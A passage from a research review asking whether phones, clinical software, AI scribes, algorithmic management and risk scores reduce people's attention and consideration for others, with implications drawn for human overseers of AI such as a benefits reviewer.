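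The evidence on contact comes from experiments. In *Digitally connected, socially disconnected*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2017) sent students at the University of British Columbia to find an unfamiliar campus building ten to twelve minutes' walk away. They randomly assigned students either to take a phone and use it to find the way, or to leave theirs locked in the laboratory. Everyone could also follow signs, wander about or ask people. Each student had 30 minutes and a wristwatch, and filled in a questionnaire after arriving or giving up.

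In the first experiment, with 92 students, over 80% of those with phones spoke to nobody on the way, compared with under 10% of those without. The phone users felt less connected to other people and trusted others less. While each student filled in the questionnaire, the experimenters dropped some pens and recorded whether the student offered to help pick them up. Phone users offered to help about as often as the others.

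The second experiment repeated the first with 182 students, but without the dropped pens. Phones again cut conversations and feelings of connection by about the same amount, but this time made no difference to trust. The table shows the average scores of students with and without phones. The last column pools the two experiments and gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A negative number means a lower score with a phone.

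| Measure | First experiment: phone / no phone | Second experiment: phone / no phone | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People spoken to | 0.29 / 2.36 | 0.30 / 2.29 | −1.93 |
| Difficulty of the search (0 to 6) | 1.54 / 3.18 | 1.15 / 3.13 | −1.14 |
| Social connectedness (1 to 7) | 4.55 / 5.03 | 4.62 / 5.02 | −0.43 |
| Trust (standardised score) | −0.17 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.15, not significant |
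| Mood (−6 to 6) | 3.03 / 2.80 | 3.33 / 2.74 | 0.25 |
| Self-rated warmth (0 to 6) | 3.26 / 3.46 | 3.36 / 3.34 | −0.06, not significant |
| Helped with dropped pens | 48.9% / 53.5% | not tested | not available |

Phones also helped the students in some ways. In the second experiment, phone users took about 12 minutes to reach the building, compared with more than 16 for the others. All the phone users found it, but 11 students without phones did not. Across both experiments, phone users were in a slightly better mood, less tense and more self-sufficient. Kushlev and colleagues calculated that the easier search improved the students' mood, but feeling less connected partly offset the gain.

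The belief that phones are bad for social life is unlikely to explain why the students reported feeling disconnected. When the researchers described the task to 102 other people and asked how connected they would expect to feel, the answers did not differ between the phone and no-phone versions. This also suggests that people don't foresee the disconnection when they reach for a phone.

The cause of the difference in connection is less clear. Students answered the questionnaire only after the walk, so phones may not have made anyone feel less connected than before. The other students may instead have felt more connected than usual, because two or three strangers had just been kind to them. If so, the phone users only missed a small benefit. The campus also made conversation easy, because it was full of people who knew the buildings and didn't mind being asked. Kushlev and colleagues would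 not expect the same result where nobody is available or willing to help.

### Phones and trust

An analysis of survey data by two of the same researchers suggests that the small losses might add up. *The Social Costs of Ubiquitous Information* (Kushlev and Proulx, 2016) used answers from 2,187 Americans in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, about how often they got information from their mobile phones and how much they trusted various groups. Those who got information from their phones more often trusted strangers, neighbours and people of other religions and nationalities less, but they did not trust their own families less. People who relied more on other sources, such as newspapers, television and the internet in general, trusted others more.

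After adjusting for factors such as age, income, education and use of other media, the study found that one standard deviation more phone use went with only 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations less trust in these groups. Kushlev and Proulx suggest that phones reduce trust by sparing people casual encounters with strangers. But after the same adjustments, heavier phone users also trusted people they knew personally slightly less (−0.07), which having fewer encounters with strangers doesn't obviously explain.

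The survey can't show whether getting information from phones lowered people's trust, because wary people may already prefer looking things up to asking. Kushlev and Proulx acknowledge that only an experiment could settle this. The survey question also covered any information people got on their phones, including news and rumours as well as directions. Kushlev and Proulx doubted that online content explained the result, because general internet use went with higher trust. However, *Internet use and social trust* cites later studies that link internet use to lower trust among both young and older people.

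Unlike the survey, the directions experiments can test whether phones cause a change in trust, but an effect on trust appeared in only one of them. The trust scale had only three questions, and the answers to them weren't closely correlated, so it may have missed a real change. An effect that builds up over years also wouldn't appear after a twelve-minute walk. For now, a lasting effect of phones on trust is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence for it.

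### What could carry over to overseers

The directions experiments support one premise of the moral deskilling argument, Vallor's claim that some technology removes occasions for practice, at least for one everyday kind of contact. Most students stopped talking to strangers when they had a phone, though nobody had told them to stop. The benefits reviewer might likewise stop calling claimants once an AI can answer her questions about their cases. The drop in contact might be smaller for her, because a student without a phone has few ways to find a building except asking, while a reviewer without an AI could look in the case file.

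The research on skill is the more natural comparison for her reading, but it doesn't support a prediction about how well she will notice people. A summary with the reason the payment stopped and the form to send is somewhat like turn-by-turn directions, because she can act on it without working out how the facts of the case fit together. Noticing the word "fridge" is also a little like noticing a landmark that isn't in the directions. But a driver who overlooks a pyramid in a virtual maze may notice people perfectly well, and the pooled correlations with navigation are small and their cause is uncertain.

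Neither line of research found a loss of empathy. The navigation studies were not about empathy and did not measure it, and Kushlev and colleagues never tested how well students understood or shared another person's feelings. They did ask students how friendly, helpful and empathetic they felt, among other traits, and used the answers to score self-rated warmth. Phones made no clear difference to that score, though people are poor judges of their own empathy.

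We learn more about moral attention from the dropped pens, since a student had to notice that someone needed help and then offer it. The small gap in helping is not good evidence of harm, but with only about 45 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

The students in these experiments were also the ones who needed help. They may have felt closer to others because strangers had been kind to them, whereas an overseer usually has something the other person needs. Calling a claimant may be tiring or upsetting, and the claimant may be angry. A reviewer who doesn't make that call could lose valuable practice in understanding people without feeling any less connected to them.

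## Do clinicians attend less to patients when a computer records and advises?

Clinicians use computers while caring for someone, so they resemble AI overseers more than drivers or students searching for a building do. Their software falls into three kinds. An electronic health record holds a patient's history, and the clinician has to read it and type into it. Clinical decision support gives alerts, risk scores or recommendations. An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, listens to the consultation and drafts the note. Records add clerical work and scribes remove some of it, so the two should have opposite effects if clerical work draws clinicians' attention away from patients. Decision support differs from both because it takes over part of the clinician's judgment.

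### Typing while someone talks

A doctor with a record open has to follow the patient's story and the software's prompts at the same time. Swinglehurst and colleagues, who studied general practices, called this a "dilemma of attention". *Digital technology in medical visits* (Marino, Alby and colleagues, 2023) reviews that work and older studies that timed or filmed consultations.

In one of these, Margalit and colleagues found that doctors looked at the screen for about a quarter of the visit. The longer they looked, the less time they spent asking questions. Doctors who typed more asked more closed questions, and their patients told them less about their health. Newman and colleagues found that silences were more likely to last over ten seconds when doctors used a computer instead of pen and paper. With a computer, patients often broke the silence with a distracting question, and doctors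 then struggled to return to the topic.

Patients change their behaviour too. Greatbatch and colleagues filmed consultations while general practitioners (GPs) were moving from paper to computers. Patients avoided interrupting a doctor who was typing, but not one who was writing by hand. A patient who waits for the typing to stop may never mention the worry that brought her in, and then even an attentive doctor will miss it.

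Much of this evidence is correlational. A doctor who takes little interest in feelings may look at the screen more, and a complicated illness gives any doctor more to read. Greatbatch and colleagues partly avoided this problem by following practices as they adopted computers, but they described how people talked and did not measure how well doctors understood their patients.

*The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (Shah, Monkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which researchers recorded ten trainee and six experienced family doctors. Each doctor saw two patients, played by actors, by video. One patient's record contained earlier notes and scans, and the other's contained no history. Doctors typically spent about 40% of the consultation on the computer when the record contained a history and 30% when it didn't. Several trainees asked about symptoms that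 the patient had already described while the trainee was busy with the record. One asked a patient whether she was married after she had mentioned her spouse several times.

These are clear lapses in listening, and they happened while doctors were using the computer. Shah and colleagues concluded that using the computer harmed communication, but that rests on one researcher's coding of the videos. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant correlation between time on the computer and examiners' scores for patient-centredness, which covers how well a doctor explores a patient's experience of illness. The study included only 16 doctors, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. It also had no comparison group working without a record, and doctors differed in how they interpreted the instruction to document everything.

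The experienced doctors spent about as long on the computer as the trainees but scored higher for patient-centredness, with a median of 12.5 against 6.0 for the patient with a history. That difference wasn't significant after correction either. If it is real, how doctors use the computer matters more than how long they use it. Doctors who tried to enter orders or book appointments while the patient was present had the lowest scores in their groups.

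### Empathy and the impression of it

A doctor can seem attentive without understanding the patient. Lanier, Dominicé Dao and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Patients Want Us to Use the Computer During Medical Encounters?*, showed 336 patients in Geneva waiting rooms several versions of the same filmed consultation. The doctors were clinical teachers who followed a script and tried to change only one computer habit between versions.

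Half of the patients who compared postures preferred a doctor who faced the patient with hands off the keyboard, while 13% preferred one who faced the computer and typed. When the doctor was typing, 39% preferred eye contact together with talk, and only 11% preferred eye contact alone. In a consultation about a hand injury and its personal consequences, 39% preferred a doctor who typed now and then and 24% preferred one who wrote by hand, so patients didn't object to computers as such.

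These preferences reflect posture, speech and timing, because nothing suggests that the doctors felt more for the patient in one version than in another. Communication training can teach these habits, but a doctor who has learned them may still misread a frightened patient. A doctor who looks absorbed in the screen may be checking whether a drug is safe for the patient.

The studies of gaze and typing support the claim that computers can interrupt conversation and make doctors miss things patients say, but not the broader claim that they reduce empathy itself. To test the broader claim, researchers could ask doctors what a patient had been feeling and check their answers with the patient, or have actors playing patients mention a worry in passing and see which doctors follow it up.

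### Advice and alerts

Decision support could affect the relationship between clinician and patient even if it required no typing. Funer, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 15 medical students and 12 trainee nurses in Germany and held group discussions with 18 patients. The study used three examples: an app that predicts the course of kidney disease, a system that recommends where a surgeon should cut, and an alarm box for people who use ventilators at home.

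Some participants, especially the trainee nurses, worried that staff would watch the screen instead of the patient. Many medical students expected to talk to patients more, because somebody would have to explain the results and their uncertainty. Some patients hoped that the software would give them more say in their treatment. Others worried about what would happen if they trusted the app over their doctor.

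One patient on a ventilator raised a problem of moral attention. A device might warn that a person is getting too much air when that person chose the setting to make speaking easier. The warning would be accurate, but a nurse who simply followed it would make it harder for the patient to speak. To avoid that, she has to notice the patient's interest in speaking, which the device doesn't measure.

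These interviews record expectations, so they can't show whether decision support makes clinicians less attentive. Funer and colleagues concluded that interviewees expected the effect to depend more on how clinicians bring the software into their relationship with patients than on what it does.

Alerts can also cause alert fatigue, in which people who receive many unimportant warnings start to dismiss the important ones too. Suppose a record shows a doctor 50 warnings a day, and 48 of them concern drug combinations that her patients have taken safely for years. She learns to close each warning before reading it, which could be dangerous for the other two. She may care about her patients as much as ever, but she has learned that the warnings rarely matter. Marino and colleagues also describe how prompts interrupt the conversation between doctor and patient, which is a problem even when the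 alert is useful.

The benefits office could have the same problem if it flagged every message that mentions medicine. If 95 out of 100 flagged messages mention medicine only in passing, the reviewer may soon stop looking for the other five. Urging her to be more compassionate probably wouldn't help much, but fewer and more accurate flags might.

### Taking the clerical work away

AI scribes let researchers test whether routine work such as documentation uses up attention that clinicians would otherwise give to patients. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of simulated primary care visits without a scribe and 11.2% with one.

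The savings in real clinics are smaller. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes or to work as usual for two months. Doctors assigned the Nabla scribe reduced their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with those working as usual. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so these averages include many visits in which they wrote notes as before.

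Use was heavier in a Wisconsin trial that randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using an AI scribe in one of three waves (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The clinicians used it for about 71% of their notes and spent about 20 fewer minutes a day writing them. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. An AI scribe may still save less time than a human one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison by Morey and colleagues across 710 emergency department encounters, in which doctors spent more time in the notes section of the record with an AI scribe than with a human scribe.

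#### Who notices a difference?

Clinicians report being much better able to attend to patients when they use an AI scribe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. Their rating of how well they could give patients undivided attention improved by about two points on a ten-point scale, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. The study had no control group, and clinicians who expected the scribe to help may have rated themselves more generously.

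In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, one clinician described being able to "forget paper, forget computer, forget everything". Another recalled joking with a simulated patient about her career as a graphic designer. These are the clinicians' own accounts of their attention.

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), outside observers watched 169 consultations with nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital and recorded a smaller improvement. Clinicians looked directly at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation when they used a scribe, compared with 69.6% when they didn't. They also spent 0.8 minutes less on documentation with the scribe. Consultations were not significantly shorter, so clinicians seem to have shifted some attention from the computer to the patient.

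This is direct evidence that removing clerical work frees attention, but it has weaknesses. The clinicians were experienced users of the scribe, chose which clinic sessions to compare, and knew someone was timing them. Of 39 patients who answered a survey after a visit with the scribe, 27 agreed that their doctor had focused on them more, but nobody surveyed patients after visits without it.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs, some before and some after the GPs began using an AI scribe. The GPs spent about 43 seconds less on documentation per consultation with the scribe, but patients' ratings of communication did not change significantly. In interviews, most patients said they had noticed no difference, though a few had noticed more eye contact. Almost all the GPs said they barely typed during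 consultations anyway, so a scribe could do little to free their attention for patients.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that 82.0% of emergency department visits with an AI scribe received the top score for listening, compared with 76.6% of visits without one. Patients seen with a scribe were no more likely to recommend the department, and differences in staffing or crowding might have affected the scores. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction in a single medical group.

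Afshar and Baumann also report that patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more present and attentive. But only 20 of the 856 invited patients took part, and those who had noticed an improvement may have been more eager to talk about it.

A randomized comparison would be more convincing. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers one, using surveys of the trial doctors' patients, but reports no results. The protocol, *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), describes 749 surveys that ask whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time. Because doctors used the scribes in under a third of visits, the comparison could miss a modest benefit.

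None of these ratings measures empathy directly. In a Duke University study, *Assessing impact ambient digital scribes*, researchers plan to ask patients how empathic their clinician seemed and to code how the clinician responded to openings for empathy, such as a patient saying that she is scared. If patients' impressions improved but clinicians' responses did not, the scribe might only have made clinicians seem more attentive.

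#### Where the saved time and the details go

Clinics can use the time that scribes save to see more patients. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reports that doctors who adopted scribes handled 0.80 (2.8%) more patient encounters a week than those who did not. Some of the Dutch GPs used the time for practice tasks, and one dealt with more complaints in each consultation. These uses may be worthwhile, but they do not give the patient in the room more attention.

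Not having to listen and compose a note at once may be restful for clinicians, even when it saves little time. *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, a report from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, quotes researchers who compared over 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. The researchers thought the modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout.

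Scribes can also discourage attention to some details. One Dutch GP became less likely to make small talk after finding that summaries were less accurate when the conversation wandered. Another said that writing the summary was part of clinical reasoning, which a scribe might remove. These are single comments, but van Linschoten and colleagues also found that notes contained about 20% fewer symptoms, but more about the treatment plan, after the scribe was introduced. A colleague who later relied on such a note could miss something the patient had said, as the benefits reviewer would if her summary left out the fridge.

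### Looking without the AI

The lapses during typing and the gains with scribes occur while the technology is in use. Colonoscopy offers evidence about what clinicians notice when they work without an aid. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and software can mark suspicious spots on the live image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance declined after they began using AI.

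That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

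A before-and-after comparison like this can't show what would have happened without the software. Detection may already have been falling, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the time of year may have made a difference. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had measured.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

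| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later examinations without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not in this comparison | 22.4%, while using AI in other examinations |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither Norwegian group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, is therefore unlikely on this measure, but a smaller one is possible. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the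 group's mix of patients had changed.

Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors did worse without AI, they were still using it in some examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people stop using the aid. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some doctors found its sound disturbing and its false alarms tiring.

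AI might help doctors learn endoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

The colonoscopy studies provide no direct evidence about empathy, because finding polyps is a perceptual skill and a doctor can miss one while caring deeply about the patient. They may provide a little evidence about moral attention, which, like finding polyps, involves noticing something that nobody has pointed out. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, which might mean that they searched less of the image.

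A benefits reviewer who gets AI flags on most messages might likewise search unflagged messages less carefully. If she switches between the two kinds every day, she is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. But a doctor can recognise a polyp without knowing anything about the patient's life. The reviewer has to picture a kitchen with no electricity, and a child who needs the medicine in the fridge, to see why the word "fridge" matters.

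## Do algorithms make managers and officials less considerate?

A manager who directs staff through software may never meet them, whereas a doctor who spends too long looking at a screen is still in the room with the patient. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, is common well beyond delivery apps. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of firms in the United States used such tools, as did an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by a trade union body.

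### A day under the app

Suppose a woman delivers meals by bicycle. The app sends her to a restaurant where the kitchen is slow, and the lift in the customer's tower block is broken, so the food arrives 14 minutes late and the app fines her. Later it gives her two orders on opposite sides of the city. By evening her rating is so low that the app suspends her account until Thursday. She has talked to cooks, customers and a few other riders, but to nobody from the firm.

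A human dispatcher would have talked with her throughout the day. He would have checked in with her in the morning, heard about the lift when she called to say she was running late, and swapped one of the two orders when she complained. Anyone who wanted to suspend her would have had to tell her and hear her answer.

Some firms keep these contacts alongside the software. HKUST's *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025) describes Li and Bitterly's survey of 400 riders in Shenzhen and Linyi, China. Half worked under an algorithm alone, which assigned orders, punished delays and dismissed riders. The others used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, changed unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. HKUST reports that riders under the algorithm alone rated their management as less kind, warm and caring, and trusted it less.

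That is not surprising, and the two groups of riders may have differed in other ways. The ratings also measure riders' impressions of management, not changes in the managers themselves. But the dispatcher also loses these conversations, which gave him reasons to think about what the job was like for the rider. If Vallor is right that moral skill needs practice, a manager who sees only a table of late deliveries may get worse at considering what riders experience.

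An organisation can also become less considerate while the people in it stay the same. Ranchordás (2022) argues in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that governments are becoming less forgiving of honest mistakes on tax returns and benefit applications as they automate. If software rejects a claim because of a wrong date, an official who would have forgiven the error never sees it, so her empathy doesn't help the claimant.

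### Do workers become less helpful?

Much of the experimental work on algorithmic management concerns how the workers it directs treat other people. Across five studies with 3,153 participants, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues found that algorithmic management reduced people's desire to help others (*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, 2023).

*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) begins with a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Those who worked under algorithms were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers adjusted for job satisfaction, income and firm size. Unhelpful people might still have ended up in the more automated jobs, so the researchers also ran a field experiment.

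Researchers paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of the workers, chosen at random, and a person did the same for the other half. The researchers then asked all the workers to advise other people on writing good slogans. Those managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good, so a firm that measured only slogans would have missed the harm.

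Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, which means treating people more like things. That would be worrying in the case of overseers, because it concerns how workers see other people in general. But a simpler possible explanation for the result on the advice measure is that someone who has just received a score from a machine may doubt that anyone will read her tips.

In another of their experiments, participants read about a workplace where a human manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. The algorithm reduced participants' motivation to help when it evaluated performance, but not when it planned schedules. Keeping a human manager therefore didn't prevent the effect. In the logistics survey, workers who had more regular contact with colleagues showed less of the decline. Such contact may protect workers, but we can't tell from a survey whether it caused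 the difference.

Algorithms can manage overseers too. A dashboard may score the benefits reviewer's speed and accuracy, and a rater who compares chatbot answers from home may get every task and warning from a platform. If automated evaluation makes people less helpful to colleagues, it could plausibly make overseers less willing to put effort into a claimant's case. The slogan experiment doesn't test this, because its workers were advising peers rather than handling a vulnerable person's case.

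### After unfair treatment by an AI

People who have lost out because of an AI's decision may also respond differently when they see someone else treated badly. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 2,425 participants. Longoni, one of the researchers, explains the game they used in plain language in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025).

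In the first phase, an allocator gives the participant a much smaller share of some money or of a task than it gives a third party, and she can only accept. The researchers tell some participants that the allocator is an AI and others that it is a person. In the second phase, the participant becomes the allocator and learns that a different person has treated someone else unfairly. She can punish that person at a cost to herself or do nothing. The last three experiments added a player who had behaved fairly, so punishing the unfair player also rewarded the fair one. This probably explains why many more people punished in those experiments.

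| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: money in both phases | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a: a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b: a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3: unfair division of time first, then choices with real consequences | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The gap appeared in every experiment, including the third, where the two phases concerned different things. Differences in blame may explain it. In Experiments 2a and 2b, participants blamed the AI less than the person for the same unfair split, and those who assigned less blame were less keen to punish injustice afterwards, according to the journal abstract of *AI-induced indifference*.

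The name "indifference" may be misleading, however. The comparison is between an unfair AI and an unfair person, and being cheated by a person could make someone unusually eager to punish the next cheat. In that case, the human allocator increased people's willingness to punish, while the AI left it unchanged. Adding a group treated fairly in the first phase would help to decide between these explanations. Punishment is also an odd measure of consideration, since people may punish from anger as well as from concern for the victim.

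In the second phase, the participant is a bystander who sees someone else being mistreated and can do something about it, much like an overseer. But the mistreatment an overseer sees is often by the AI itself. If people blame an AI less for an unfair decision, a reviewer may react more mildly to a chatbot that brushes off a claimant than to a clerk who does the same. However, the experiments measured how victims assigned blame, and a reviewer whose job is to catch the chatbot's mistakes might be stricter.

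### What a risk score does to a decision

The best-designed experiment on decision-makers is in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes*, by Green and Chen (2021). A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial has to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss the trial or be arrested again, and weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty and the hardship to the family. Green and Chen tested the claim, made by supporters of risk scores, that the scores help with the estimate and leave the weighing to the judge.

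Their 2,140 participants were members of the US public, not officials. About half read short profiles of defendants, and the rest read profiles of applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants estimated the risk and others made the decision, and a random half saw an algorithm's risk score. The researchers gave no one both tasks, because estimating risk would have made people think about it more when they decided.

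The researchers then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk, using this model:

log-odds of detention or rejection = *a* + *b* × perceived risk + *c* × score shown + *d* × (perceived risk × score shown)

"Score shown" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score changes only people's estimates, *c* and *d* should both be zero. A positive *c* means that people who see the score become harsher at every level of risk, and a positive *d* means that they give more weight to each extra point of risk.

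In the jail decisions, *d* was positive and *c* was negative. The score made participants more lenient towards defendants whose risk they put below about 42% and harsher towards those they put above it. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points at 60%. Participants detained fewer people overall with the score (42.1%, against 44.5% without it). But white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, and Green and Chen estimate that the new weighting alone widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points.

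The loan decisions changed more. The score cut participants' average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, so they should have approved more loans. But rejections stayed about the same, at 23.1% with the score and 22.1% without it. Participants who judged an applicant's risk to be 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejecting the applicant if they hadn't seen the score, and an 18.8% chance if they had. Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only the estimates of risk.

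The loan result has a weakness. Green and Chen inferred the decision-makers' beliefs from the estimates of other participants, who could earn a bonus for accuracy. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, they might have kept their old estimates and rejected the same applicants as before, which would appear in the model as greater caution. This could explain part of the effect, but not why they also turned down slightly more of the applicants who would have repaid (18.5% against 17.3%).

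Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, even though they gave risk more weight. Managers' reports about such tools are therefore hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the working paper on the OECD survey, managers often said that the tools had improved their decisions. They also worried about unclear accountability and poor protection of workers' health. They may be right about all of this, but a manager who had started to give less weight to a worker's circumstances might not know it.

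Green and Chen's participants gave more weight to the one consideration that had a number attached. They did not become colder generally, since they released more defendants. In the benefits office, a fraud score on each message might have the same effect. The reviewer would still know that medicine matters, but might give less weight to the fridge because it had no score.

### Distance, and filtered faces

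When AI changes how people weigh a decision, it may also change how they feel about it. *Reconfiguring Empathy*, a 2026 conference paper by Eva-Madeleine Schmidt of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, examines how AI affects the emotions behind administrative decisions and donations. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, preliminary data showed that people who received AI recommendations approved fewer cases than a control group and felt more certain, more psychologically distant and less responsible.

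This study comes closest to testing whether AI advice makes officials less considerate, and its results are consistent with that worry. But the summary gives no effect sizes, and an AI that recommended many refusals would lower approvals even if nobody's feelings changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary how often the AI recommends approval and see whether distance still rises.

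Schmidt's work on faces goes against the worry. *Filtering out Empathy* (Schmidt, 2025) examines whether AI filters that alter people's facial expressions reduce empathy, and whether people choose them as an excuse to give less. Participants chose between authentic and filtered videos, then decided how much to donate. In an initial study, filters that made faces neutral had no significant effect on empathy or donations. According to the vendor's account of the 2026 paper, neutral faces modestly raised both. Either way, removing visible distress did not make people less generous. However, the filter left the person's face on the screen, whereas a risk score replaces it.

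### Officials with real cases

Professionals often resist algorithmic scores more than volunteers do. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Children with the top score had a 35% chance of removal, compared with less than 5% for those with scores below 9.

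The researchers found that a high score changed the caseworkers' decision in only two of 207 reports. The teams mostly ignored mid-range scores. When a score conflicted with their judgment, they explained that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and didn't account for its present circumstances. They weren't hostile to the tool in principle.

Encouragingly, these caseworkers kept considering the family when the score suggested a different conclusion. But they discussed each report as a team, so a colleague could ask about something the score left out. The benefits reviewer usually has nobody to do that. The recordings were also made soon after the county introduced the tool, so they can't show whether the caseworkers still questioned its scores years later. Dismissing a score isn't always considerate, either, because a team that explains away a correct warning may leave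 a child in danger.

Some longer-term evidence comes from judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less. In the 2024 version, Stevenson and Doleac add that judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had aims besides those the algorithm served.

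The judges came to rely on the score less over time, so reliance doesn't always grow with habit. But the study tracked the sentences they gave, not their empathy or moral attention, and judges have far more independence than a manager with targets to meet. The experiments on algorithmic management measured people once or over a short task, so they can't show whether managers become less considerate over months or years.

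### When advice makes people more careful

AI advice may sometimes make decision-makers more considerate. Rubin and Benbasat (2026) argue this in *Evidence for the Emergence of Compassionate Decision Making in the Presence of AI Advice*, a paper for an information systems conference. Their earlier paper, *Evidence for enhanced bias-control when using AI recommendations* (2025), suggests one way this could happen. They treat AI advice like advice from a member of a group, and propose that because people have often heard AI can be biased, they watch for bias in its advice and this makes them check their own biases too. Initial results from an online experiment supported the idea.

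If suspicion of AI makes people look harder at a case, it could also make them notice the person in it. That would fit the Colorado caseworkers, who went back to a family's circumstances when they doubted the score. The benefit would then depend on distrust, and might fade as the AI became more reliable and people came to trust it. Schmidt's finding of greater distance could therefore hold for people who trust the advice, while those who distrust it become more compassionate.

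Managers who can overrule an algorithm may also do so out of kindness. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's performance ratings. They departed from the ratings to protect their relationships at work, so the algorithm hadn't removed their concern for the people they managed. But this is the partial concern that Bloom criticises, and it may not help a worker the manager never talks to, such as the rider with the late delivery.

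Managers' financial incentives also matter. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans, with an AI's predictions of who would default. Participants were more likely to overrule the AI when an explanation showed that it had marked down women or non-white borrowers, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, participants still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.

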